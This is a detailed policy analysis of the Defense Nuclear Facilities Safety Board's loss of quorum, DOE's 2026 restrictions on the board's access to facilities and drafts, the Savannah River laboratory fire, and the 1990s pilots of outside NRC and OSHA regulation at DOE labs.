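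The count of 36 is a little generous. GAO treated all 19 of the Inspector General's recommendations as complete without checking any of them independently, although the Inspector General's office still had four open. GAO also assessed whether the board had improved its management, not whether DOE's facilities had become safer. The rise in the staff score is harder to dismiss, because the people surveyed had lived through the earlier period or worked with others who had.

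Some of the unfinished work was routine, such as reviewing the board's internal directives. Almost 60 percent of the roughly 150 directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024 because managers kept putting technical oversight first. Officials also spent 18 months writing a plan for recruiting and keeping staff, issued it in late 2024, and withdrew it in February 2025 to bring it into line with an executive order. The board is independent of DOE but not of the President, who also decides whether it has any members. GAO wanted a version of the plan that assigned responsibilities and set deadlines. According to GAO's later update, the board submitted an annual staffing plan in January 2026, which the government's personnel office approved, and expected to finish revising the larger plan in fiscal 2027.

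The Academy's recommendation of "refreshing" the board's membership was one of the five recommendations that the board had not fully carried out, and it could not do so alone. Morale was very low in 2017, when all five seats were full, and much better in 2024, when the board had only two or three members. Two survey scores do not prove much, but filling the seats evidently does not guarantee a board that works.

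### How the seats emptied

The board needs three members for a quorum. Before October 2023 it had never lacked one.

| Date | Event | Members remaining |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A member resigns | 2 |
| July 2024 | The Senate confirms Patricia Lee | 3 |
| January 31, 2025 | Chair Joyce Connery retires | 2 |
| October 18, 2025 | Acting Chairman Thomas Summers's term ends | 1 |
| October 18, 2027 | Lee's term ends | 0, without new appointments |

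GAO says the quorum was restored in July 2024, but the board announced Lee's arrival on September 4, according to its *Press Releases* list. Counting from September 4, three members worked together for less than five months before Connery left.

The rules on terms make vacancies harder to fill. A five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat expires, even if the seat is empty, so a slow confirmation leaves the new member less time to serve. Lee took her seat nearly two years into her term, and GAO reported that she is not eligible for a second one.

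Since 2019, Congress has also generally required members to leave when their terms end unless staying would preserve a quorum. Board officials told GAO that the change was meant to ensure turnover among members who were not cooperating with each other. It did so, and everyone who sat on the board during the 2018 reviews has left. But by October 2025 Summers could not use the exception because, as Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Acting Chair Summers enters home stretch* explained, there was no quorum to preserve. The exception can help a board of three keep its quorum, but it no longer applies once the board is down to two and needs its remaining members more.

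President Biden tried to add another member in May 2024 by nominating William "Ike" White, who was then running DOE's cleanup office, according to the Department of Energy's *William "Ike" White Nominated by the President to Serve* (2024). White never joined the board. His background was fairly typical of recent candidates. Summers had been a senior adviser at NNSA, and Lee had spent two decades in leadership posts at the Savannah River National Laboratory. The law bars sitting members from working for DOE or its contractors, but few people know plutonium facilities well without having worked for one or the other.

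President Trump had sent the Senate no nominations by November 19, 2025, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). But Shetty reported that the board had given the White House a list of possible nominees, and the White House press office told Malone that it was interviewing candidates. Summers told Exchange Monitor in *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future* that he understood two people were being vetted. In early December 2026, there was still no sign of a nominee.

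Even a prompt nomination might come too late for Lee to overlap with her successors. Summers told Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB praises former Acting Chair Summers* (2025) that he and Lee had each waited roughly two years between the White House's first call and confirmation. The Senate voted on Lee about 17 months after Biden publicly announced that he intended to nominate her. At that pace, a candidate announced in December 2026 would arrive around May 2028, seven months after Lee's term ends. Lee could stay only if the Senate confirmed two people by October 2027, since one new member would leave the board with two, which is not a quorum. The Senate can move faster than it did with Lee, but if it doesn't, the board will probably have no members for a time.

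The vacancies have the same effect on the board's powers whether or not anyone intended them, and it is not clear that anyone did. Senator Ron Wyden told Malone that the administration was starving the board of resources and manpower. But ExchangeMonitor reported that the White House asked Congress to increase the board's funding, partly because of the growth in nuclear weapons work. An administration trying to close the agency would be unlikely to ask for that. Neglect explains the vacancies about as well as hostility does, especially since the board first lost its quorum under Biden.

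### What the board lost and what it kept

According to GAO, the statute limits the board to essentially non-binding advice only after it has lacked a quorum for a year. During the earlier gap, this allowed the board to issue its January 2024 recommendation on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, even though it had only two members. That is still its most recent recommendation.

Summers and Lee issued no recommendations during the months in 2025 when they were the only two members. They relied instead on reporting requirements, and sent several in the days before Summers left. On October 10 they asked for annual briefings on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. On October 16 they asked about the long-term storage of radioactive material at Hanford. On October 17 they sent the results of an investigation into the quality of safety components at Pantex, which workers' allegations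 had prompted.

DNFSB (2025) told Energy Secretary Chris Wright in a letter that Summers would delegate certain authorities when he left, including the power to issue reporting requirements while the board lacked a quorum. DNFSB's *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure* (2025) described the recipients as "designated senior officials". Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) called Lee the acting chair, but she signed the board's letters in April and July 2026 as "Board Member".

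The board's one-year grace period ended on January 31, 2026, and it has since been unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. GAO's account leaves some doubt about whether the board lost those powers then or the previous October, when it fell to one member.

The staff can still read safety analyses, inspect buildings and write reports. But without a quorum, the Board cannot issue recommendations, which require the Secretary to take a public position. The staff can put the same conclusion about a hazard in a letter, but the Secretary does not have to accept or reject it. Board officials also feared that DOE would take their letters less seriously without a full board of nuclear safety experts behind them.

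Allison Bawden, another GAO director, told Malone in October 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence of safety eroding while the board lacked a quorum. But nine months is a short time to look for an effect on rare accidents, and the board could still issue recommendations for most of that time. Bawden called the concern about losing that power "rational".

### Whether DOE must answer a board of one

In an April 29, 2026, letter to Wright, DNFSB (2026) reported that some of DOE's career officials said the department had not answered certain requests because the board lacked a quorum. The board replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. It added that the chairman had expressly delegated some of his authorities and that staff held certain board functions by delegation, as the Atomic Energy Act allows.

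Only the board has described the officials' position, and Wright has not publicly adopted it. He had not answered the letter by July 10, according to the report to Congress by DNFSB (2026). The claim is still worth testing because, if it were right, a President could release DOE from its duties to the board by leaving seats empty.

The board's lack of a quorum does not explain DOE's behavior well. In December 2024, when the board had three members and therefore a quorum, DOE postponed a new nuclear safety order that it had promised in response to a recommendation, and then missed the later deadline too. In September 2025, when the board had only two members and no quorum, DOE briefed it on safety equipment at a Hanford waste evaporator and on aging escape hoists at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. DOE officials told GAO that year that the board's status did not affect their daily dealings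 with it.

The legal claim is weakest for obligations that DOE acquired before the board lost its quorum. Two of the reports that DOE failed to deliver in early 2026 were annual reports on criticality safety and on the tritium plant at Savannah River. The board had required the first in January 2022 and the second in early October 2023, about two weeks before it announced that it had lost its quorum. The officials do not explain why a valid requirement should lapse because members later left. DOE's duty to give the board access to sites and information comes from the statute and did not require a board vote.

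New reporting requirements are a harder case. If GAO is right that after a year the agency can essentially offer only non-binding advice, it is not obvious how a departed chairman's delegation lets the staff or a single member keep imposing binding deadlines. The board's voting raises a similar problem. GAO described the procedure for written votes as needing three voting members, yet the board included a record of such a vote with its March 2026 letter on changes to DOE's safety rules, when only Lee could have voted (DNFSB 2026). The delegations may cover this, and the board clearly thinks its requirements remain valid. But DOE's lawyers would have grounds to dispute that, which they would not have if the board had three members.

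### The fire at the Savannah River laboratory

The staff's reports do not depend on a quorum, because their purpose is to inform people of what happened. In March 2023, for example, the board's reports described an accidental release of 4,700 gallons of water in the filter system of the Los Alamos plutonium facility. Some of the water overflowed into the basement. The Santa Fe New Mexican based its article *Uncontaminated water accidentally released into basement of LANL plutonium facility* on these reports and noted that such reports usually appear about three weeks after an event.

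A more serious test came on October 28, 2026, when a fire broke out at the Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina. The site declared an emergency at 5:39 p.m., stopped incoming traffic and told employees in affected areas to shelter unless they were involved in the response. In its first statement, the site reported no contamination outside the affected facility, according to the Associated Press' *Fire at South Carolina national lab* (2026).

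The board later published a much fuller one-page report, which La Nación summarized in *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. Workers had been using remote tools inside a protective enclosure to recover a rare type of plutonium from components last used about five decades ago. They were trying to remove residue from filters when it reacted and caught fire. They had done this before with small amounts, but that day they were using "orders of magnitude greater quantities".

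The enclosure's halon gas extinguisher did not put out the fire. It released the gas into the room instead, and a worker suffered skin and eye irritation and temporary shortness of breath. The fire burned for 45 minutes. Some first responders had trouble getting through security because their badges lacked the right designation. The site stayed closed for about four hours while crews put out the fire and workers tested for radioactive contamination, finding none.

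NNSA responded that it was reviewing its emergency response plans and that the public had never been at risk. The contamination tests are consistent with the statement about public risk, but that statement does not address the board's main concerns, which were dangers to workers and obstacles to responders. It also does not explain why anyone approved such a large increase in the amount of material, which is probably the most important question about the accident.

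Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, read the report as describing "a chain of errors" that could have had much worse results. He thought the workers had used an untested method, which is slightly too strong. They had tried it on a small scale, but a reaction that is harmless with a little material can produce dangerous heat with a lot. Tom Clements, director of the watchdog group Savannah River Site Watch, called on DOE to release its own report on the fire and explain how it would change the procedure.

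The public might not have learned these details. In July 2026 the board had stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports while it worked with DOE on how to review them for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Either the suspension had ended by the time of the fire report or the board made an exception.

The fire happened at the laboratory where Lee had spent much of her career, and as the only board member she could not leave the matter to colleagues. There is no evidence that her history there influenced the report. With a quorum, the board could also have called a hearing on how the laboratory approved the work, or issued a recommendation. Without one, the strongest step it could take was to impose a reporting requirement, and by that autumn DOE had left several of those unanswered.

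## The 2026 memorandum and the refused requests

The unanswered reporting requirements were part of a wider dispute over what the board may see. On March 10, 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the cleanup office, sent DOE's field office managers a memorandum about dealing with the board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the full text to its April 29 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright and argued that several passages conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act.

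### What DOE told its field offices

McConnell and Sosson wrote that DOE must cooperate fully with anything the statute authorizes the board to do. But they said field offices had sometimes complained that the board's staff sought access or claimed jurisdiction beyond what the law allows. They gave no examples. They told the field offices to watch for overreach in four areas:

- The board's staff cannot direct operations, and field offices may disregard any attempt to do so.
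- DOE will not give the board draft standards or "executive deliberative information", because the board may examine only standards that currently apply.
- The board has no authority over non-defense or non-nuclear facilities, even when they share a site with defense nuclear facilities.
- The board's functions generally exclude the safety of atomic weapons, and DOE will not help it exercise excluded functions.

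An employee who believes a request may be outside the board's authority, or who is unsure, must not immediately hand over information or commit anyone's time. The employee must tell the board that DOE needs to review the request, then refer it to headquarters and DOE's lawyers for a decision. McConnell and Sosson set no deadline for that decision. Where existing DOE orders conflict with the memorandum, staff must follow the memorandum until DOE rewrites the orders.

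DOE revived only part of its 2018 order. McConnell and Sosson did not limit the board by hazard category, and they counted employees and contractors among the people whose safety the board considers, as Congress had required in 2019. The board did not dispute that it cannot direct operations, but it disagreed with DOE about the other three areas and the new review procedure.

### Which reading of the statute is stronger

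Congress did confine the board to defense nuclear facilities, as DOE says, but that limit does not settle who decides what information the board needs. The statute entitles the board to whatever it "considers necessary to carry out its responsibilities" and allows refusal on only two grounds, both of which concern the individual who is asking. McConnell and Sosson cited the section that contains these grounds as proof that DOE may deny requests, but did not mention how narrow the grounds are.

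The board's reading is clearly the stronger one, because a building outside its jurisdiction can affect one it oversees. The sprinklers in the Los Alamos plutonium facility, for instance, could lose their water after an earthquake because weaker buildings nearby share the supply. DOE could reply that information about an outside building is never necessary to the board's responsibilities, whatever the board thinks. That might be true of a civilian accelerator far from any weapons work, but it isn't true of the buildings near the plutonium facility. Congress also strengthened the board's right of access in response to DOE's 2018 claim that it had the power to decide what was necessary.

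DOE has a better textual argument about drafts. In a letter of March 17, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) noted that the statute defines standards as including all applicable DOE orders, regulations and requirements, and a draft does not yet apply to anyone. But "including" suggests that the list is not complete, and the board must also advise on measures that DOE should adopt. The 2019 amendments are a bigger problem for DOE, because their ban on publishing deliberative information implies that the board will receive some. DOE's own May 2024 staff guide acknowledges that the board may obtain such information.

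McConnell and Sosson also invoked the executive privileges of the President and the Secretary. Advice to the President may have some constitutional protection that a statute can't remove. That protection seems unlikely to cover an ordinary draft of a radiation safety rule, especially since the two officials described the board as part of the executive branch.

DOE's position is weakest on weapons information. McConnell and Sosson relied on the sentence that excludes weapons safety from the board's functions but left out the next sentence, under which the board "shall have access to any information on atomic weapons" that DOE holds and the board needs for its work. The board accepts that it does not oversee weapon design, but it cited a conference report on the defense act for fiscal 1992 and 1993, in which Congress expected the Secretary to supply weapons information that the board needed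 to oversee other matters.

The review procedure is also hard to reconcile with "prompt and unfettered" access, since any employee who is unsure about a request can start a legal review with no time limit. If DOE wanted consistent answers, it could have set a deadline of a few days for its lawyers. The board's acting general counsel sent these objections to the general counsels of DOE and NNSA on March 18 and asked for a meeting. Neither had replied by April 29. DOE's lawyers may have better arguments than those in the memorandum, but they had not shared them with the board.

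### Explicit and constructive denials

Summers (2025), the board's twice-yearly report to Congress for July 2025, listed no refused requests. The following January, Lee (2026) again reported no formal denials but listed five concerns, mostly about late responses. DOE soon resolved one of them by delivering an overdue report on safety controls at a Hanford waste evaporator.

On July 10, 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight explicit denials in the first half of the year and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

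| What the board asked for | NNSA's response |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety and operations call with its sites | The call is only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Reports by two senior managers in Nevada, and notices of planned startups | Supplied with parts blacked out |
| The schedule of safety basis work in Nevada | Supplied with parts blacked out |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 field office | Contains deliberative information |
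| To observe planning sessions on infrastructure upgrades | Predecisional, and largely about facilities outside the board's remit |
| Technical reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | Only for internal purposes |
| To observe a council that plans subcritical nuclear experiments | Refused after an "internal review" |
| That council's schedule of experiments | Goes beyond the board's mission |

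All eight refusals came from NNSA, although a cleanup official had co-signed the memorandum. The memorandum cannot have caused all of them, because NNSA refused to restore access to the safety call on January 28 and stopped sending the Nevada reports the next day, six weeks before McConnell and Sosson wrote to the field offices. NNSA staff did cite the memorandum when they withheld the Y-12 highlights and blacked out the Nevada documents.

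The board listed another 17 items as constructive denials, its term for requests that DOE has left unanswered for so long that it amounts to a refusal. About 13 of these are separate matters, because the board included two requests "for completeness" after events had overtaken them, and two others asked DOE to explain why it had not answered earlier ones. That is still a lot for an agency that had reported no denials a year before.

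The claim about the board's history is plausible but hard to check, because the board's reports on refusals begin only in the second half of 2019. There is no comparable count for the period when DOE enforced its 2018 order most freely.

In April, the board asked Wright either to grant its staff's outstanding requests or to deny them formally, as the statute provides, and he did neither. The board therefore had refusals from NNSA staff but no explanation from the official legally responsible for them. In May, Wright sent Congress the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), but that annual report covers a year that ended in September 2025, before NNSA issued these refusals.

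### The electrical testers at Pantex

Technicians at Pantex use electrical testers when they work on nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send electricity into a nuclear explosive. The testers also check whether certain safety components inside the weapons work, and the plant's safety basis relies on those components. If a tester wrongly passes a broken component, the plant will be relying on a protection that doesn't work.

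The board's staff began reviewing the testers and requested 33 documents: 4 from NNSA headquarters, 16 from Pantex and 13 from Sandia National Laboratories. NNSA cooperated at first, meeting the staff at Pantex on January 28 and 29 and arranging a session with Sandia on February 10. On March 11, the day McConnell and Sosson electronically signed the memorandum, NNSA paused its support while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. It had not answered the board by July 10.

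This case is borderline. A component inside a warhead is part of the weapon, and the board has no role in weapon safety as such. But the testers are equipment at a defense nuclear facility, and the danger arises from work technicians do there. NNSA had also accepted the board's 2019 recommendation on nuclear explosive operations at the same plant. Even if NNSA were right about the components, the statute would still entitle the board to the information about them that it needed to review the work. The board has not reported that any tester is unsafe, but it was unable to finish the review that might have shown whether one is.

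### The redacted Nevada reports

The board has no resident inspector at the Nevada National Security Site, so its engineers rely on visits, meetings and paperwork. Two assistant managers at NNSA's field office, one for safety and one for operations, write reports every two weeks, and the board's staff had long received copies. NNSA stopped sending them on January 29 without telling the staff. After the staff asked again on March 19, NNSA resumed sending them but blacked out anything it considered unrelated to defense nuclear facilities. It also cut off the staff's access to site databases in February and to regular meetings about safety bases in March.

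NNSA argues that the board has no use for information about facilities it does not oversee. The board replied that the redactions hide information it needs to judge conditions at the facilities it does oversee. Because the board cannot see what NNSA removed, it cannot prove that any redaction concealed a hazard, and NNSA has little reason to fear being caught if one did. The redactions also create work, because someone at NNSA has to read each report and sort its contents.

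NNSA still allows the board some access to the site. Board staff inspected facilities there on April 16. They met the field office's general counsel the same day to discuss its "recent trend" of denying access under the memorandum, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). Later that month, another team of board staff discussed earthquakes with the site's contractor. Some structures in the Device Assembly Facility do not meet the seismic requirements assumed in its safety basis. The contractor was reworking its calculations and considering whether to modify the buildings.

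The field office had also recently ordered a change in how the site defines its boundary. Analysts estimate the public's dose at the boundary, so moving it can change how much protection DOE requires of a building. The board's staff asked whether the change might affect the structures' safety classification. This connection would be difficult to notice in a report with the apparently unrelated parts blacked out.

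The board is especially concerned about PULSE, a laboratory roughly 1,000 feet underground at the site. Scientists there conduct subcritical experiments, which combine high explosives with nuclear material in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction, to learn how the weapons in the stockpile are aging and performing. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026) explains that before each experiment, the site has to produce two safety papers showing that the device brings no new hazard into its nuclear facilities. The board's staff want the council's schedule, which they last received in February 2025, so that they can plan their own reviews.

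Geological faults run through the laboratory's tunnels. Experts have known about them since at least 1989, but nobody has established whether they are still active. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* reports on a 2026 talk by the board's staff to seismologists. In some places the rock on one side of a fault has shifted by more than 17 feet, the height of the tunnel. Austin Powers, an engineer at the board, said the main fear was that an earthquake would topple something onto an experimental package outside its container and set off the package. The explosion could expose workers, and possibly people in surrounding communities, to radioactive material.

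A large shift millions of years ago is not alarming in itself. DOE says the faults do not currently qualify for the national database of faults that have moved within the past 1.6 million years. But earlier surveys mapped the faults without dating them, so their absence from the database is weak evidence that they are inactive. DOE told the board in December 2024 that NNSA was planning to investigate, but the board's staff said in 2026 that it had still taken no substantive action. Meanwhile, NNSA is enlarging the laboratory to run experiments more often.

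The laboratory is also the best example of delay changing a decision. In 2025, the board's staff spent five months trying to discuss a plan to exempt PULSE from DOE's requirements on underground facilities, automatic fire suppression and workers' safety in a fire. NNSA's own experts had compared the options and concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. Lee told Congress that NNSA's leaders conditionally approved one anyway, before the board's staff could finish their review.

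### The permanent exemptions at Pantex

NNSA has also granted permanent exemptions from the safety basis requirements in Part 830 for two Pantex projects, the Zone 4 Material Access Area and the Material Staging Capability. NNSA's safety office wrote technical reviews to support the approvals, and the board asked to see them by May 8, 2026.

According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, NNSA refused on June 2 to share the reviews because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The statute contains no such ground for refusal. The usual argument for protecting internal advice is also weaker here than for drafts, because NNSA had already approved the exemptions. Sharing the reviews could not disrupt that decision, though it might make future reviewers less candid.

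The exemptions may be justified, since a rule can be a poor fit for a particular building, and the reviews may explain why it was in these cases. But an exemption that never expires never comes up for renewal, when someone would ordinarily ask whether it still makes sense. Of the eight explicit denials, this one is the hardest to defend, because the board was asking for the reasons behind a finished decision about a facility's basic safety requirements.

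### How the board lost sight of the rules

DOE was rewriting many of its safety rules at the same time. Its main initiative, Project Velocity, grew out of a memorandum of October 17, 2025, and covered roughly 80 orders. DOE later renamed it the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. By mid-August 2026, DOE had revised or canceled about 58 directives, according to Exchange Monitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). Many of those directives may be unrelated to nuclear safety, but a month earlier the board had complained to Congress that it could not see large numbers of draft safety directives and regulations.

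The board used to see drafts through DOE's Review and Comment system, in which DOE's specialists and the board's staff could object to a proposed change before it took effect. DOE had agreed in the 2022 memorandum of understanding that the board would take part. The system was still working in early 2025, when NNSA issued new rules on explosives in January and on evaluating nuclear explosive operations in April, adopting most of the board staff's suggestions on both.

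Progress then slowed or stopped on several other standards. The most important was a new order on safety bases, which DOE had promised after the board's 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements. DOE had resolved the board's outstanding concerns in the latest draft but did not issue it. DOE's staff also agreed to the board's edits to a standard for storing plutonium, but DOE did not issue that either. By March 2026, the board could not draw up its annual list of standards to review because it no longer knew which ones DOE was changing.

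One of the withheld drafts concerned 10 CFR Part 835, the rule that protects DOE's workers from radiation. The Secretary approved a revision in a January 2026 memorandum. The board had asked for the drafts and for a Secretarial memorandum on eliminating ALARA from all DOE directives and regulations, but DOE had provided neither by July. ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") is the principle that employers should reduce radiation doses as far as is practical, even when doses are already below the legal limit. Without these documents, the board could not tell what would replace the principle or advise on whether the replacement would protect workers equally well.

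DOE also planned to put expiration dates on some of its regulations. The board asked for a list of them by December 18, 2025, but never received one. In May 2026, DOE issued a direct final rule inserting "sunset" provisions, which make a regulation lapse unless the agency acts to keep it. The board learned which regulations DOE had chosen only when the rule was published, too late to advise DOE on the choice.

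The board also could not see plans that might affect safety at plutonium plants. In August 2025, NNSA set up a team to speed up pit production, and the team's charter mentioned reducing safety basis requirements and reevaluating criticality controls. The board asked for the team's draft action plan by October 24. It later asked for a 120-day study of pit production by DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments. By July 2026, the board had received neither, although DOE had finished the study.

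Some of the loosening began before Wright took office. In December 2024, DOE stopped requiring its nuclear facilities to use NQA-1, a widely accepted engineering standard for quality assurance, and dropped its requirements for safety software from the same order. The board objected the following month that safety controls might become less reliable and that field offices would have more to check. This was an ordinary dispute in which DOE told the board what it was doing, the board disagreed, and DOE kept its decision.

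### Fewer people to do the checking

When the board sees less, DOE depends more on its own specialists, and DOE has been losing them. According to a GAO report described in Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, Hanford's federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025, and 29 of the engineers and scientists who left were critical to the site's mission. (The two totals imply a loss of about 31 percent, not the 37 percent in the headline.) Most left through the Trump administration's deferred resignation program. Across DOE's cleanup sites, GAO counted 59 vacancies of high concern because the positions were key to safety.

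Officials told GAO that the vacancies had not yet stopped any work, but they worried that the remaining employees would burn out. Replacing people takes time, since an engineer with two to five years at Hanford can still count as new, and qualifying as a project director can take up to a decade. DOE aimed to add 22 federal workers at Hanford in fiscal 2026, less than a quarter of the number it had lost.

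In July 2025, the board had asked for briefings twice a year on how DOE would keep its safety oversight adequate and independent while it reorganized. DOE never scheduled the first briefing, which was due that August. In December 2025, NNSA canceled both of its directives for headquarters reviews of nuclear safety. Its chief of defense nuclear safety had carried out these reviews every two years for nearly two decades.

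### The argument for reform

The laboratories' directors think DOE has kept adding rules without removing old ones. Wilden reports in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* that Thom Mason of Los Alamos and Kimberly Budil of Livermore supported Project Velocity at a conference in January 2026. DOE often wrote rules in response to particular incidents, and officials then found them politically difficult to remove. The directors described a shift from duplicate reviews and custom rules to commercial construction standards and risk-based oversight. They also expected AI to help with the analysis where the hazards permitted.

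Their complaint is reasonable. A requirement can remain in force after the problem that led to it is gone, and a slow review also harms safety if it delays the replacement of old equipment. Consultation with the board had been slow, too. Almost five years after the board's 2020 recommendation, DOE still had not issued the order on safety bases. But the board and DOE had largely agreed on the draft order by the time DOE stopped working on it, so further consultation was not holding it up.

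Mason supported the reforms but said they would last only if the laboratories performed better while still protecting workers, the public, nuclear materials and secrets. Failure, he said, could lead a future administration to restore the old rules. This is a good reason to let the board read the drafts, because outside engineers might find a cut to the rules that would later cause an accident. DOE would still be free to ignore their advice.

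Mark Davis, the deputy director for operations at Los Alamos, gave an example of improving efficiency without weakening safety rules. The laboratory expanded the entrance to its plutonium facility from two lanes to five, which cut workers' waiting times by 60 percent. Davis later told the county council that the wider effort aimed to deliver what the country needs "more efficiently and effectively" and at a reasonable cost, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026).

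DOE gave a fuller defense of its related new orders for experimental commercial reactors. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that DOE had cut more than 750 pages from these orders and shared them with reactor companies but not the public. DOE said that removing unnecessary rules would encourage innovation without jeopardizing safety, and that it expected to publish the orders later in the year. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, replied that relaxing standards in secret would not build public trust. Although the orders concern new reactors and do not show what DOE changed at its weapons sites, DOE's handling of them shows that it was willing to consult the companies it regulates before outsiders could see the text.

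### The dispute through December 2026

The board's letters led outside groups and at least one senior member of Congress to criticize DOE. In June, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026) complained that DOE was withholding information from the only outside safety watchdog while loosening the rules. DOE did not immediately respond to a reporter's question about the July letter, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026).

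Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, told the Seattle Times in August that it was "crucial" for the board to be able to enter nuclear facilities, investigate and advise DOE. Savannah River Site Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) quotes her and calls DOE's conduct illegal. The statute supports that charge for several of the refusals, particularly the withheld Pantex reviews. The statute is less clear about meetings, because Congress gave the board access to facilities, personnel and information but did not say whether its staff may attend NNSA's discussions.

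The Arms Control Association went further in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a notice for a November 12 briefing with the board's former chair Joyce Connery, writing that the apparent purpose of Project Velocity was to weaken safety regulation and oversight. The evidence for that motive is thin. The directors' stated aim was faster work, and some of the rules they want to remove may add nothing to safety. But DOE has made the accusation harder to answer by withholding the drafts from the people best placed to identify those rules.

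The association also said that DOE was still denying the board's requests. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), published on November 23, described the continuing restrictions in Nevada, including the redacted reports, the experiment schedules and the databases. The board's next report to Congress will cover July through December 2026 and should appear in January 2027 if the board follows its usual timetable.

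## The trial of outside regulation at the civilian science laboratories

The board's disputes with DOE concern only defense nuclear facilities, and the ten laboratories under DOE's Office of Science have very few of those. Argonne in Illinois, Lawrence Berkeley in California, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the others do mostly civilian research, using accelerators, lasers, toxic chemicals and varying amounts of radioactive material. They have no equivalent board. In the 1990s, DOE offered to accept stronger oversight than the board's, from outside regulators that could inspect its facilities and punish violations. It tested the idea, found that it could work, and then withdrew its support.

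### DOE's offer to end self-regulation

Outside regulators already had some authority over DOE. A 1984 court decision required the Department to follow federal hazardous waste law (GAO 1998). In 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that DOE would also seek outside regulation of worker safety. The Department said it would phase out self-regulation over ten years, starting with legislation by 1998, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998). Congress held hearings in 1994 on extending outside regulation to nuclear safety but passed no law.

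DOE then asked an advisory committee whether and how outsiders should regulate its nuclear facilities. The department chose the committee's 25 members to represent public, state, tribal, regulatory and industry interests (Department of Energy, 1995). John Ahearne, who ran the scientific society Sigma Xi, and Gerard Scannell, president of the National Safety Council, co-chaired it. According to a letter from the department's acting under secretary (Grumbly, 1996), the committee reported in December 1995 that existing agencies should regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites, which would have included the weapons sites.

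The committee called the widespread contamination at DOE's facilities, and the immense cost of cleaning it up, "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". It also concluded that DOE had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. Both points apply better to Hanford than to a physics laboratory, since weapons production caused the worst of the contamination. The members disagreed about remedies. One participant's letter to the co-chairs, on the website of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1995), described a "considerable diversity of ideas as to fixes".

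O'Leary set up a task force under Thomas Grumbly to plan the change. In 1996, a DOE working group concluded that outside regulation could improve safety, remove the conflict of interest in self-regulation, bring DOE into line with ordinary practice, and earn public trust. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, was more cautious. In June 1997, he agreed with the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a trial rather than go directly to legislation.

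### How the pilots worked

The NRC (1997) planned six to ten pilots over two years. It completed three, none of which involved defense work. They covered the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, a radiochemistry center at Oak Ridge, and a basin at Savannah River that received used reactor fuel from other sites. The NRC (1998) was also scheduling a pilot at the Pacific Northwest laboratory in Washington State, but that pilot was not among the three it reported on. The pilots were a very small sample of the about 3,500 nuclear facilities that DOE had at the time.

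The NRC called its method "simulated regulation". Its staff compared each facility with the safety standards they thought appropriate and identified what would have to change, but their findings had no legal force. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most American workplaces, joined later at the direction of Congress. OSHA had run an earlier trial at Argonne in 1996. It now inspected Berkeley and Oak Ridge and calculated the fines it would have imposed.

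OSHA's simulated fines came to $75,000 at Oak Ridge and $58,000 at Berkeley. Its inspectors found 75 violations at Oak Ridge and classified 54 of them as serious, including two that required immediate correction. OSHA officials said this was about what they would expect at a commercial site of similar size. Jones (1999), a GAO official, reported these results in testimony to Congress, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*.

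### What each agency concluded

The NRC thought the pilots had gone well. It found that regulating the three sites would require few, if any, changes to buildings, procedures or safety programs (NRC 1999). It could license Berkeley and the Oak Ridge center immediately. The Savannah River basin would need some changes first, but the NRC found no problem there that required prompt correction.

DOE focused on the cost of the transition, which it estimated at $7 million to $23 million for the three sites. The estimates ranged from $170,000 at Berkeley to as much as $12.8 million at Savannah River. DOE also expected inspection-related expenses of $2 million to $4 million a year, and it warned that costs at Berkeley alone could be up to $75 million higher if the NRC applied its rules inflexibly. The NRC thought these estimates were too high. The two agencies had agreed to write a joint report,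 but the NRC wrote its own, partly because of this disagreement.

GAO found that the $75 million was the cost of dismantling two disused accelerators, which the laboratory had always planned to pay. The figure came from a 1992 report, and laboratory staff had given DOE newer data showing that the work would cost about half as much. The NRC had also told DOE that it would probably grant a waiver to give the laboratory more time. Jones found a similar problem at Oak Ridge, where DOE had included $4 million for radiation alarms although the NRC expected to waive that requirement too.

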